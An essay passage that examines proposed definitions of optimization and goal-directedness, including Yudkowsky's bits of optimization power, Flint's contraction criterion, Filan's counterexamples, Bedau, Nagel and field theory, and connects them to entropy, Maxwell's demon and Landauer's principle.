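*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight possible outcomes. If an agent achieves the second best, two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimization power. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst zero.

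Unlike the contraction criterion, this measure requires a ranking of outcomes, but it can score a single outcome instead of needing many runs. The two share a weakness. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the score ignores how many attempts the process made and mostly reflects the size of the outcome space. Yudkowsky agreed that effort is a separate matter, which the measure was not meant to capture.

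The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, criticized a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan's first counterexample, from Abram Demski, is a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. The water would probably evaporate or spill without the lid, so the definitions count the lid as optimizing the amount of water in the bottle. But the lid is only a rigid object made by somebody who wanted the water to stay there.

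Suppose that without a lid, each of 100 drops of water would have an even chance of still being in the bottle after a month. With the lid on, all 100 remain. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes without a lid is that good for someone who wants to keep the water, so the result scores 100 bits.

Filan concedes that this objection is not decisive against Yudkowsky, who adds the condition that talk of optimization is justified only when no better description makes it unnecessary. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that always lands heads, which we can describe without adding that the coin wants to land heads. Similarly, it is simpler to call the lid a rigid object of a certain shape than to call it an optimizer. The condition would also exclude the clearing loop, since we can just say that it always writes zeros.

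But it makes the answer depend on what the observer knows. Anyone with Flint's source code can calculate every guess in advance and doesn't need to say that the program is seeking a root. Filan wanted a definition that programmers could use to check source code for an optimizer before running it. A condition that stops holding once they understand the code is of little use for that.

Flint treats the bottle cap differently. The basin of attraction and the target set both consist of the arrangements in which all the water is inside the bottle. If somebody takes a water molecule out, the cap does nothing to bring it back. The system therefore doesn't move from a larger set into a smaller one, and the contraction is zero bits, where the calculation above gave 100. The results differ because Yudkowsky's kind of measure compares the outcome with what would have happened without the cap, while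 Flint compares it with where the same system started.

### Who draws the basin?

Flint's reply seems to depend on which arrangements the basin includes. Another commenter asked why it should include only those with the water already inside the bottle. Suppose the bottle stands in a sealed room, and the basin includes every arrangement of the water molecules, inside the bottle or out. Suppose also that the bottle has a cap that lets molecules in but not out. Such a cap would need a supply of energy. Molecules outside will sooner or later hit the cap and go through, until all of them are in the bottle.

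The bottle with the special cap is an optimizing system only under the wider basin, because in Flint's original basin the water starts inside the bottle and stays there. The bottle, the cap and the behaviour of the molecules are the same in both descriptions. If the bottle fills a thousandth of the room, switching to the wider basin raises the contraction from zero to about 10 bits for each molecule.

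The objection does not make the ordinary cap a counterexample, because molecules outside it do not get in, however widely the basin is drawn. But it does show that nobody should be free to choose the basin that determines the verdict. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* offers a remedy by defining the basin as the largest set of surroundings in which a pattern reaches its target. Under this definition, the special cap has a basin much larger than its target and the ordinary cap has a basin equal to its target, whatever anyone had in mind beforehand. The definition also corrects Flint's account of the square-root program by giving its basin the limits in the table above.

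The observer still has to make two choices, however. The first is the target. Water in an ordinary capped bottle settles at the bottom from any arrangement after shaking, so the same bottle passes if the target is "water at the bottom". The second is which states count as possible. This choice is how the added variables that reset to zero could inflate a contraction. Defining the basin as the largest set that works doesn't prevent this, because the added states all lead to the target too.

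### The liver

Filan's second counterexample, the liver, is harder to dismiss by finding a simpler description, because a liver is complicated. If it were missing or behaved very differently, its owner would die and stop earning money. With the rest of the body as it is, the liver could do little more to raise the owner's bank balance. The liver therefore optimizes its owner's income under a definition that compares the outcome with what would happen otherwise. Filan finds it more accurate to say that the liver detoxifies the blood, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

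Flint replies by considering the person together with the rest of the economy. Starting from any state in which the person is healthy and wants money, this larger system tends towards states in which the bank balance is high, despite many obstacles, so it is an optimizing system. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint holds that there may be no answer to whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing, just as there may be no answer to whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

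This is persuasive for systems such as trees, but it concedes too much here. People can tell that the liver is not pursuing money, and a disturbance can show why. When the route to money changes, for instance because the person's employer goes out of business, the person will look for another job, while the liver will go on treating the blood much as before. An observer who records only where the whole system starts and ends would miss this difference, because seeing it requires looking at how the parts respond during a run.

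Filan later found a case of the opposite error. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a decent Go player tries to win, unaware that a top professional is standing behind them, ready to take over if they start making bad moves or vanish. Removing the player would improve that side's chances, so a definition based on what would happen without the player implies that the player is not optimizing for a win. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case correctly, at least against a weaker opponent. That definition applies to the whole arrangement, since play leads to a win from many positions. But this would also be true if the player chose moves at random and the professional stepped in every time.

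Filan suggests that a definition should refer to the internal details of an algorithm. Gradient methods would then count as optimization because each step improves the objective a little. Flint's program meets that condition everywhere in its basin. Hofmann proves that steps this small always reduce the error, even when x jumps to the other side of zero. But the clearing loop also meets the condition if the objective is to have fewer ones in the memory, because each write either removes a one or leaves the count unchanged. Filan offered the idea only as a starting point, and wrote in a later review that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had yet produced the kind of definition Filan had asked for in the essay.

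### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three scales for comparing optimizing systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how severe they can be, without changing where it tends to go. Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. Retargetability is the extent to which a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system.

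| Scale | Square-root program | Clearing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Recovers from changes to x that stay within its basin | Recovers from every change to the memory it clears |
| Duality | High: instructions act on x | High: instructions act on the memory |
| Retargetability | High: changing a 2 to a 3 makes it find √3 | High: changing the stored value makes it write another pattern |

Neither program is robust to changes in its own instructions. When the step size in Flint's program is raised from 0.001 to 0.15, most starts that do not diverge end with x alternating between about 1.03 and 1.61. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, almost every start diverges when the step size is above 0.25. Other small edits leave the program working but change its target. For example, replacing the minus sign in the update with a plus sign makes zero the target for every start between −√2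 and √2.

Flint suggests that this last kind of change, which moves the target but keeps the tendency to reach it, may point towards something like the concept of an agent. That is plausible for a robot like the one that moves a vase, but the clearing loop is just as easy to retarget. If the loop copies a stored pattern of n bits, an engineer can give it any of 2ⁿ targets, and it will reach each of them from every start. The loop does at least as well on each of Flint's scales as the program that has to search for its answer.

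*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because a small change that an engineer could make on purpose could also come from the surroundings. One of its examples is a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer. Changing the input changes the output, so the pattern is not robust in surroundings that can alter its input. Similarly, Flint's program recovers if somebody overwrites x but finds a different root if somebody overwrites the 2. Both numbers are in the computer's memory, so calling the program robust requires deciding beforehand that x is being optimized and that the 2 is part of whatever is optimizing it.

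## A marble in a bowl and a swinging pendulum

A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls back and forth until it stops at the bottom. If somebody pushes it up the side, it returns there. The marble meets every clause of the contraction criterion, but almost nobody thinks it has a goal.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. An equilibrium system settles into rest or a steady state under ordinary physical forces. Some equilibrium systems do seem to have goals. Bedau's example is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both change their rate when the animal drinks or sweats. But a great many equilibrium systems are like the marble, including cooling cups of tea and ponds that go flat after a splash. These false positives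 occur naturally, unlike the memory-clearing loop, which somebody had to write.

### What friction does and what gravity does

The state of a pendulum consists of its angle, θ, and the rate at which the angle is changing, v. If γ is the damping rate (how strongly friction and air resistance slow the bob), g is the strength of gravity and L is the pendulum's length, then

dθ/dt = v

dv/dt = −(g/L) sin θ − γv

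Each state is a point on a graph, with the angle θ along one axis and the speed v along the other, and a range of possible starts is a patch with some area. To find how fast the patch grows or shrinks, we add up how much each variable's rate of change depends on that variable. The rate of change of θ doesn't depend on θ, and the rate of change of v falls by γ for each unit of v. The total is −γ, so the area shrinks as e^(−γt).

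With γ at 0.1 per second, the area shrinks in a minute to e^(−6), or about 1/400, of its original size, and the entropy falls by about 8.7 bits. For small swings, this means that the width of the swing and its top speed both fall to a twentieth of their original values, so a swing of ten degrees shrinks to half a degree.

Every patch shrinks at the same rate, so unlike the earlier figures, this one does not depend on how likely each start is. But it assumes that the observer can measure finely enough. With instruments that distinguish a thousand angles and a thousand speeds, the pendulum has only about 20 bits to lose, which takes a little over two minutes.

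The equations can also be run backwards, so anyone who knew the pendulum's exact state could work out its starting state. Two pendulums that start differently never reach exactly the same state, but their states become too close to tell apart. Entropy can therefore fall even though the map from starting states to end states is not strictly many-to-one.

Without friction, γ is zero and the area never changes, so the contraction criterion excludes the pendulum. This is right, because a push gives the pendulum a different swing, which it then keeps. *The ground of optimization* likewise excludes a satellite, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

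Friction alone makes the area shrink, so a pendulum with the same damping would lose 8.7 bits a minute on the Moon or in deep space too. Gravity makes the bobs all stop in the same place. In deep space, each bob would drift to a stop at whatever angle friction left it.

Flint overlooks friction in arguing that a billiard table is not an optimizing system. Flint's reason is that moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all stop, and Flint adds that the table has no dimension along which it is robust. But friction brings all the balls to rest whatever anyone does to them. The table therefore qualifies if the target is "all balls at rest", and fails only if the target specifies where the balls lie.

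### Shrinking without settling

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below. Its three variables describe how fast the fluid turns over and how its temperature varies:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The usual settings are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The same sum as before is −(σ + 1 + β), or about −13.7, so any volume of starting states shrinks by a factor of about 860,000 per unit of time, which is a loss of nearly 20 bits.

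Yet the system never settles. Its state circles one of two loops, switching between them at irregular intervals. Two starting states that differ by a millionth of the width of the region where the state ends up typically follow unrelated paths after about 15 units of time. A small ball of starting states flattens in one direction much faster than it stretches in another, so its volume shrinks even as it becomes a thin, folded sheet that spreads over the whole region.

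ρ, which represents the strength of the heating, does not affect how fast volumes shrink. At ρ = 0.5, the system comes to rest at x = y = z = 0 from every starting state, and volumes shrink exactly as fast as in the chaotic case.

Whether the chaotic system meets the criterion depends on what "narrow" means. The outcome is about as narrow as possible by volume, because practically every start leads to a final region that has no volume. But an observer who divides each axis into a thousand steps begins with about 30 bits of uncertainty and still has about 20 at the end, because the region is almost a surface.

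A defender could require the target to be small in every direction. That would exclude the Lorenz system but still include the marble. It would also exclude Flint's tree, whose branches can end up in countless arrangements.

### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel added an independence condition to exclude the marble. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 1980) summarizes his account as requiring that a goal-directed process be plastic and persistent, and that the variables controlling it be independent within their normal range. Two variables are independent if any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment. The marble fails this condition because its distance from the bottom of the bowl fixes how hard gravity pulls it back.

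Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau tries five readings. The loosest requires only that some two of the variables governing the system be independent. It excludes an ideal pendulum but counts one that hangs from a rubber band as goal-directed, because the band's length changes with temperature, which does not depend on gravity. A pendulum that hangs from a drifting balloon also qualifies, because gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. So do most real pendulums, because conditions such as air resistance change. This reading is too loose, since people would not say that a pendulum acquires a goal when its string starts to stretch.

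Bedau next requires two independent forces that bring the system back. Only gravity brings back the rubber and balloon pendulums, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both restore the blood. A steel bob swinging above a magnet also meets this requirement, through gravity and magnetism, even though it is just a pendulum.

Requiring the two forces to work together would correctly exclude the system with gravity and magnetism, which act independently. But it would also wrongly exclude the regulation of water in the blood, a standard example of a goal-directed system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the amount of water in the blood and not to each other.

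On the fourth reading, whatever pushes the system away from its goal must be independent of whatever brings it back. This excludes all the pendulums, but it also excludes nearly everything that does have a goal, because a system that pursues its goal successfully makes corrections that match the disturbances.

Nagel revised his own account in 1977 to disregard any match that the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two weights on arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the machine is built and not from a law of nature.

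Bedau answers that the same is true of the bowl. If somebody shatters it or slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back, so the match between push and pull depends on the bowl's structure too.

Only the shape of the bowl ties the slope under the marble to the marble's position, just as only the linkage ties the governor's arms to the engine. No law of nature requires the ground to rise on every side of a marble, and on a board tilted by hand, any slope is compatible with any position. A defender of Nagel might say that the cases differ, because a disconnected governor still has arms that can move, while a shattered bowl has no restoring force left to vary. But the comparison with the tilted board doesn't depend on breaking the bowl.

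Bedau also considers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's condition that the causal connection between the disturbance and the correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau replies with a preposterous pendulum whose steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the band. Bedau argues that no amount of added machinery makes the pendulum goal-directed.

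Bedau's contraption is a weaker example than the others. The waterfall and the bridge change the strength of the pull or the length of the band, but the bob's position still acts directly on the force that returns it. Someone who thinks complexity matters could insist that the complexity must lie between the error and the correction, as it does in negative feedback, and this example doesn't test that requirement.

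### Does the end have to be good for something?

Bedau concludes that adding another physical condition will not exclude the marble, because the marble lacks something that is not physical. On Bedau's account, an equilibrium system is not goal-directed if the behaviour that maintains its equilibrium has no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs feeds the woodpecker, and a steady engine is useful to the people who run it, but a marble can come to rest without benefiting anything.

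Bedau tests this by adding value to the example without changing the mechanics. In one case, an animal's organ of balance works like a marble in a bowl, and the animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In another, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how steady it is. The marble rolls as it did before, but now it has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau denies that the complexity of the larger system makes the difference, since a planetary system can be extremely complex and have no goals.

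If this is right, measuring the marble's contraction cannot settle whether it serves a goal, because the loose marble and the one in the organ have the same starting states and the same end state, and lose the same number of bits. A defender could reply that the goal belongs to the whole animal, which regains its balance from many postures, and that the loose marble is not part of anything comparable. That is a fair answer to the example, but the loose marble still passes the test.

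The account depends on what "good for" means. For Bedau, X is good for Y if X promotes Y's interests or is part of them, and those interests don't depend on the value anyone else places on Y. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The whirlpool over a bathtub drain also needs a constant supply of water to keep going, but it has no interests, so the water isn't good for it.

Bedau says that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would take a theory of value, but does not supply one. This is a serious gap, because a test for goal-directedness should tell apart things like a plant and a whirlpool. The obvious solution, defining a plant's interests as reaching its natural ends, is circular because interests are already being used to explain goals. Bedau replies that other theories of value avoid the circle, and that even if two ideas can only be understood together, we can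 still learn something about each from the other.

In a note, Bedau presents value as a necessary but not sufficient condition for goal-directedness, so the account avoids some easy counterexamples. For example, rain that runs downhill and fills a pond is good for the frogs, but helping them is not a goal of the rain's movement. The account leaves open what else a goal-directed system needs.

The same note loosens the condition further by not requiring the system to do any good, as long as "an appropriate person" believed or intended that it would. This covers a useless machine whose inventor hoped it would do good, but it doesn't obviously cover a moth that keeps flying back to a lamp. The moth gains nothing and nobody supposes that it does, yet it looks about as goal-directed as a woodpecker. Bedau could reply that the same reflexes help moths in other circumstances, but then the value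 of a behaviour would depend on what it does elsewhere.

Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, also gives up on reducing goals to mechanics, but leaves the question of value aside. Tugby argues that goals are real features of the world and that many of them rest on powers, which a thing has whether or not it ever uses them. A knife can cut even if it never cuts anything. On this view, many runs converging on one outcome could be evidence of a goal, but the goal would not consist in that convergence.

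### Accepting the marble

The other option is to accept that the marble counts as goal-directed and say that this matters less than it seems to. *The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system, because it recovers from changes to its position or speed but not from being turned into a cube.

Flint then adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, a ball moved only by gravity gets stuck behind it, but the robot can lift the ball over. Flint concludes that robustness is a continuous scale with no sharp boundary, and that the plain ball is near one end.

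Flint can accept this because an optimizing system, in Flint's sense, doesn't have to have a goal. Accepting it for the contraction criterion means giving up a yes-or-no test. Ranking systems on the scale is also difficult, because the robot overcomes more kinds of obstacle than a plain ball but is vulnerable to more kinds of damage, and its place depends on how one weighs the two. Cutting a wire can disable the robot, and changing a sign in its code can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Few changes that small would stop a plain ball from rolling down.

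Counting bits doesn't distinguish the two systems either, at least as Flint describes them. Both start with the ball anywhere in the valley and end with it at the bottom. If the valley has 1,024 distinguishable places, each system removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the ball's position. The systems differ only if the starting states include barriers. If half of them do, and each barrier blocks the way down, the plain ball reaches the bottom half the time, while the robot's ball always does.

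The most useful lesson of Flint's comparison is that a "broad" set of starting states should include different obstacles as well as different positions. By that standard, the marble's basin is narrow, and contraction still helps to identify goal-directed behaviour. But the criterion doesn't specify how many kinds of obstacle are enough.

Field theory goes further by treating a goal-directed thing as a small entity inside a larger field that guides it. Daniel McShea introduced the theory in 2012 and has since developed it with Gunnar Babcock and others. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) use "field" for any physically extended structure that acts consistently on what it contains, including the earth's magnetism, a chemical gradient in an embryo and the sloping bank of a lake.

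The field can always redirect the entity because it is present wherever the entity strays. Some dung beetles, for example, use the light of the Milky Way to roll their dung balls away from the pile in a straight line. The beetles lost their way when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky.

A ball in a bowl also has a field, gravity, so it counts as minimally goal-directed. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, add hurricanes, which form over warm oceans and restore themselves after a disturbance. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea count even a rock falling down a well as goal-directed, but not as an agent, because all its guidance comes from outside. They compare the rock to a swimmer swept out to sea by a rip current. A swimmer who leaves the shore to get away from noisy children moves in the same direction,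 but their own wants guide them.

Field theory therefore needs a scale as well. McShea and Babcock measure the degree of goal-directedness by the number of nested levels of guidance and the number of such systems running side by side. The beetle has many levels, compared with one for the ball.

The theory ranks beetles above marbles, as it should, but the basis for the ranking is doubtful. If a hollow marble with a ball bearing inside is dropped into a bowl, the bowl guides the marble and the marble's inner wall guides the bearing, which makes two levels. The theory seems to imply that this arrangement is more goal-directed than a solid marble, but there seems to be little reason to accept that.

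McShea and Babcock contrast goal-directed things with a thrown ball, which doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind and so lacks persistence. But gravity still brings the ball to the ground, with or without the gust. The rock in the well seems more directed mainly because the walls leave it only one place to land. As with the billiard balls, whether the thrown ball counts as goal-directed depends on which target the observer picks.

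Contraction remains important in field theory because the theory identifies the systems it sets out to explain by their persistence and plasticity. But the theory attributes the guidance to the field, and the pendulum shows that the field is only part of the explanation. Without friction, gravity would pull the marble towards the bottom just as strongly, but the marble would never stop there. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that a field is necessary but not sufficient.

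Nagel objected that if all equilibrium systems were accepted, "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and become superfluous. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* responds to the related charge that the idea of a field is too broad, saying that it is no broader than the idea of a mechanism. That is true, but nobody relies on the word "mechanism" to distinguish woodpeckers from marbles. If "goal-directed" no longer distinguishes them either, we have to rely entirely on the scale to do so.

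Bedau adds that identifying goals by end states would assign the wrong goals to systems that have gone wrong. Suppose a disease makes an animal's body hold its blood at 95% water instead of the usual 90%, and the blood returns to 95% after every disturbance. By this method, the body is now aiming for 95%, but most people would say that it is still aiming for 90% and failing.

### Goals and the people who see them

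The remaining answer is that a system that behaves like the marble is goal-directed only if people take a suitable interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this for three reasons. First, it implies that there would be no goal-directed systems without humans. Second, people take no interest in most of the goals of living things, and there are surely species that nobody will ever discover. Third, somebody may care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, perhaps because of a bet, but that does not give the marble a goal.

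These are good arguments against a theory based on interest, but they are weaker against the version that Okasha discusses. In that version, the common feature of goal-directed processes is that they strike us as the work of something that is consciously aiming at an end, or of a designer who was. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. Bedau's third reason doesn't apply to this version, because a gambler can care where a marble stops even if the marble doesn't seem to be trying to get there. A supporter can answer the other two reasons by saying that a system is goal-directed if it would strike us this way if we saw it.

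Okasha takes this view seriously partly because no account based on behaviour and organization has excluded the marble. Such accounts also fail to explain how a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up. Okasha thinks the main alternative is to look for an inner representation of the goal, which a marble plainly lacks.

The problem with relying on impressions is that they change. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recognized this. Before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and they stopped when they understood the physics better. Nagel thought it an open question whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. His own condition has a similar weakness because, as Suppes explains, variables count as independent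 only relative to known laws. The discovery of a new law could therefore mean that a system no longer counts as goal-directed, even though the system itself has not changed.

On this view, contraction still helps explain why some things look purposeful but, as Samengo concedes, it isn't enough on its own. Suppose somebody fixes a strong magnet under a table and puts a steel ball at various places nearby. The ball rolls to the same spot every time, and a child who doesn't know about the magnet may well think the ball wants to go there. When the child looks under the table, that impression will probably disappear, even though the ball still rolls to the same spot.

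## A gas that spreads and a gas that a demon sorts

A gas released into an empty box settles as reliably as a marble in a bowl, but its entropy rises. Suppose a partition holds N molecules in the left half of a sealed box, and somebody removes the partition. The molecules soon spread through the whole box. Each can then be in twice as many places as before, which adds one bit of uncertainty per molecule. The gas's entropy therefore rises by N bits.

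Now suppose the molecules start out spread through the box and something moves them all into the left half. Their entropy falls by N bits. Gases don't do this by themselves, but in the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that could watch single molecules and open a door only for some of them. This being, now called Maxwell's demon, originally separated fast molecules from slow ones. Samengo uses a simpler version, which lets molecules through the door from right to left but never back.

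### One gas, two descriptions

Whether the contraction criterion can tell these gases apart depends on what counts as a state. A microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a coarse description that many microstates share, such as "all the gas is in the left half".

The gas can start behind the partition in the left, right, top, bottom, front or back half of the box. From any of these six starts, it soon fills the box evenly, and if a fan blows it into a corner, it spreads out again once the fan stops. An observer who records only macrostates sees six starts lead to one end. If the six are equally likely, uncertainty falls by 2.6 bits, so the gas meets the criterion just as the marble does.

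An observer who counts microstates finds the opposite. With 100 molecules, the entropy rises by 100 bits if the observer knows which half the gas started in, and by 97.4 bits if the observer doesn't.

The equation given earlier for the loss of information assumed that the start fixes the end. When chance plays a part, as it effectively does for a molecule in a gas, the equation needs another term:

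H(X) − H(Y) = H(X | Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the end state, and the first term on the right is again the remaining uncertainty about the starting state. The second term is the uncertainty about the end state that remains once the starting state is known.

Suppose each half of the box is divided into 1,024 places, and one molecule starts somewhere on the left. Its final position gives no clue to where it began, so the first term is 10 bits. It could end in any of 2,048 places, so the second term is 11 bits, and the molecule's entropy rises by the difference, one bit. The phrase "many starts, one end" refers only to the first term.

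*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a process replaces its current state at every step with one picked at random from all the possible states. The new state reveals nothing about the old one, yet entropy stays at its maximum throughout. A process can therefore erase all information about its starting state without narrowing the range of outcomes.

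Samengo distinguishes two ways that information can disappear. In an ordinary closed system, the final macrostate does not reveal the initial one, but the final microstate would still reveal the initial microstate. In a goal-directed system, even the final microstate does not reveal the initial one, because the missing information has passed outside the system. Samengo ties goals only to this second kind of loss, so the spreading gas is consistent with that account, but it is a counterexample to the contraction criterion if "states" can mean macrostates.

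### The universe as a whole

Comparing the target set with the basin of attraction also excludes the spreading gas, as long as the observer counts microstates. Suppose "evenly spread" means that each half of the box holds between 40 and 60 of the 100 molecules. About 96.5% of all arrangements fit this definition, so going from all arrangements to the target is a contraction of only 0.05 bits. By comparison, only about one arrangement in 10³⁰ has every molecule in the left half.

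In *The ground of optimization*, Flint applies the same reasoning to the whole universe and concludes that it is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system tends to increase, so the universe is heading for a state of maximum disorder, which could be seen as its target. But nearly all possible configurations of matter are already close to a uniform gas. The only ones in the basin but outside the target are highly unusual configurations that contain things like stars and galaxies.

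I think this is the right answer, but it depends entirely on how we count states. If we list macrostates, with one entry for each way of placing the galaxies, every entry leads to the same uniform gas, so by that count the universe's states contract at least as much as those of any other system.

### Why microstates never merge

Under the exact laws of classical mechanics, the complete microstate of a closed system determines its past as well as its future, so two different microstates never lead to the same one. Liouville's theorem extends this to continuous quantities. A set of possible microstates may change shape over time, but its volume stays the same. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh compare the microstates to a moving fluid made of points that never appear or vanish. Quantum mechanics has an equivalent rule.

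A small example in Yudkowsky's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008) shows how one part of a system can contract anyway. System X has eight possible states and system Y has four. X starts in state 1, while Y may be in any of its four states. The laws of this small world then produce the following changes:

| Start | End |
|---|---|
| X1, Y1 | X2, Y1 |
| X1, Y2 | X4, Y1 |
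| X1, Y3 | X6, Y1 |
| X1, Y4 | X8, Y1 |

Y has gone from four possible states to one and lost 2 bits of entropy, while X has gone from one to four and gained 2 bits. The four starting states have led to four different end states, so none have merged. Yudkowsky remarks that a refrigerator works the same way.

The example also shows how total entropy can rise when no microstates appear or vanish. Tracking exactly which states X can reach may be too difficult. An observer who remembers only that X is between 2 and 8 assigns it log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, which raises the total by 0.8 bits. Much the same happens to the spreading gas. Its possible microstates form fine threads running through the whole space, and any simple description of them has to include the gaps between the threads.

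Contraction can therefore occur only in part of the world or in a coarse description of it. The damped pendulum follows this rule. The area of its possible states shrank by a factor of 400 in a minute, but its two equations left out the air and the pivot, whose molecules take up the missing information as heat.

This is a problem for Flint's definition, which requires an optimizing system to be physically closed, so that it includes both what does the optimizing and what it acts on. If every microstate in the basin of a closed system ends up in the target set, the target set must be at least as large as the basin. A closed system can therefore meet the definition only if a "configuration" specifies less detail than a microstate.

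Flint's example of builders in a sealed chamber illustrates this. The chamber holds food, a power source, building materials and a blueprint. If somebody sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. The bricks go from many possible heaps to one house, but the chamber as a whole does not end up with fewer possible microstates, because the builders also turn food into warm breath, and the molecules of warm air can be in vastly more states than the food could.

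Flint discusses a related difficulty. If the chamber stays sealed long enough, the power runs out, the house decays and only a uniform gas remains, so in one sense there are no optimizing systems at all. Flint proposes either assuming an outside source of power or asking only where the system tends up to some time T. Assuming outside power also solves the microstate problem if heat can leave the chamber, but then the system is no longer closed.

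### Into the demon's memory

The demon has to obey the same laws. Suppose it has sorted one molecule, which is now on the left. The molecule may have started there or come through the door from the right. We can't tell which from the molecule, so the demon's memory must differ between the two cases.

Ebtekar and Hutter break the process into two steps. Let x be a list of which half each molecule is in, and let 0 stand for a blank memory or for a gas entirely on the left. Writing the memory first and the gas second,

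(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0)

The demon first copies the list into its memory, then uses the copy to move the molecules. Both steps are possible because each sends different lists to different results. The table shows the entropy in bits, counting only which half each molecule is in.

| Stage | Gas | Memory | Shared by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demon looks | N | 0 | 0 | N |
| After it has recorded the gas | N | N | N | N |
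| After it has moved the molecules | 0 | N | 0 | N |

The total entropy is the entropy of the gas plus that of the memory, minus the information they share, and it never changes. A demon working at a door would probably need more than N bits of memory, because it has to make a decision every time a molecule approaches.

The demon can't finish by blanking its memory, (x, 0) → (0, 0), without increasing entropy elsewhere, because that step would send every possible list to the same result. An engineer who knew x could build a machine to undo that particular list, but then the machine's design would contain a copy of x.

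The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that clearing a memory gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Samengo leaves out the ln 2 and gives the minimum as kT, which is 44% too high. For a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, clearing one bit per molecule gives off at least 1.7 kilojoules. The herded gas could do at most 1.7 kilojoules of work by pushing a piston back across the box at that temperature, so a demon that clears its memory gains no net work.

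Clearing a memory is itself a contraction, as in the loop that writes zeros. Lecture slides from NYU depict a memory of n bits as a row of n cylinders, each holding one molecule, in the left half for a 0 or the right half for a 1. Setting every bit to 0 means pushing every molecule to the left, which is what the demon originally did to the gas.

Philosophers still argue about the reasoning behind Landauer's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy*, attempts to decide whether a logical operation must release heat because of its logic alone have exposed many open questions in the foundations of the subject. The NYU slides include an objection from John Earman and John Norton that some demons don't seem to process information. A one-way valve, for example, is only a flap on a spring. It fails because a flap light enough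 for one molecule to push open also jitters at random and lets molecules back through. The argument from reversibility doesn't depend on settling this, because microstates never merge, whether or not the mechanism counts as a memory.

### Three ways to pay

In a 2025 post, *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar, sorts the possible ways of offsetting a local fall in entropy into three types. An agent can release heat into the environment. It can measure the thing it is acting on and keep the information in its own memory, as the demon does. Or it can use information it already has.

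The equations for the last of these divide the world into an agent A, a subsystem S that the agent acts on, and an environment E that is independent of both. Let I(A;S) be the mutual information between A and S, meaning the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. At the start, the total entropy is

H(A, S, E) = H(A) + H(S) − I(A;S) + H(E)

The agent then uses what it knows to remove the shared information from the subsystem, leaving itself and the environment as they were. For the new subsystem S′,

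H(S′) = H(S) − I(A;S) and I(A;S′) = 0

so the new total is

H(A, S′, E) = H(A) + [H(S) − I(A;S)] − 0 + H(E)

which equals the old one. The subsystem has lost I(A;S) bits and nothing else has gained any. Yudkowsky gives an example in which a demon knows which of four states some water is in. Each has 2 bits of entropy and they share 2, so together they have 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. Once the demon has used its knowledge to put the water into a single state, the demon has 2 bits, the water has none, and the total is still 2.

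This is the second half of what the ordinary demon does. Daniel C points out that a demon that records the gas and then moves it uses mutual information in the second step. The agent must have acquired that information earlier and can use it only once. Ebtekar and Hutter show that if the molecules move before the demon acts, so that its record no longer matches them, the mutual information is lost and total entropy has risen.

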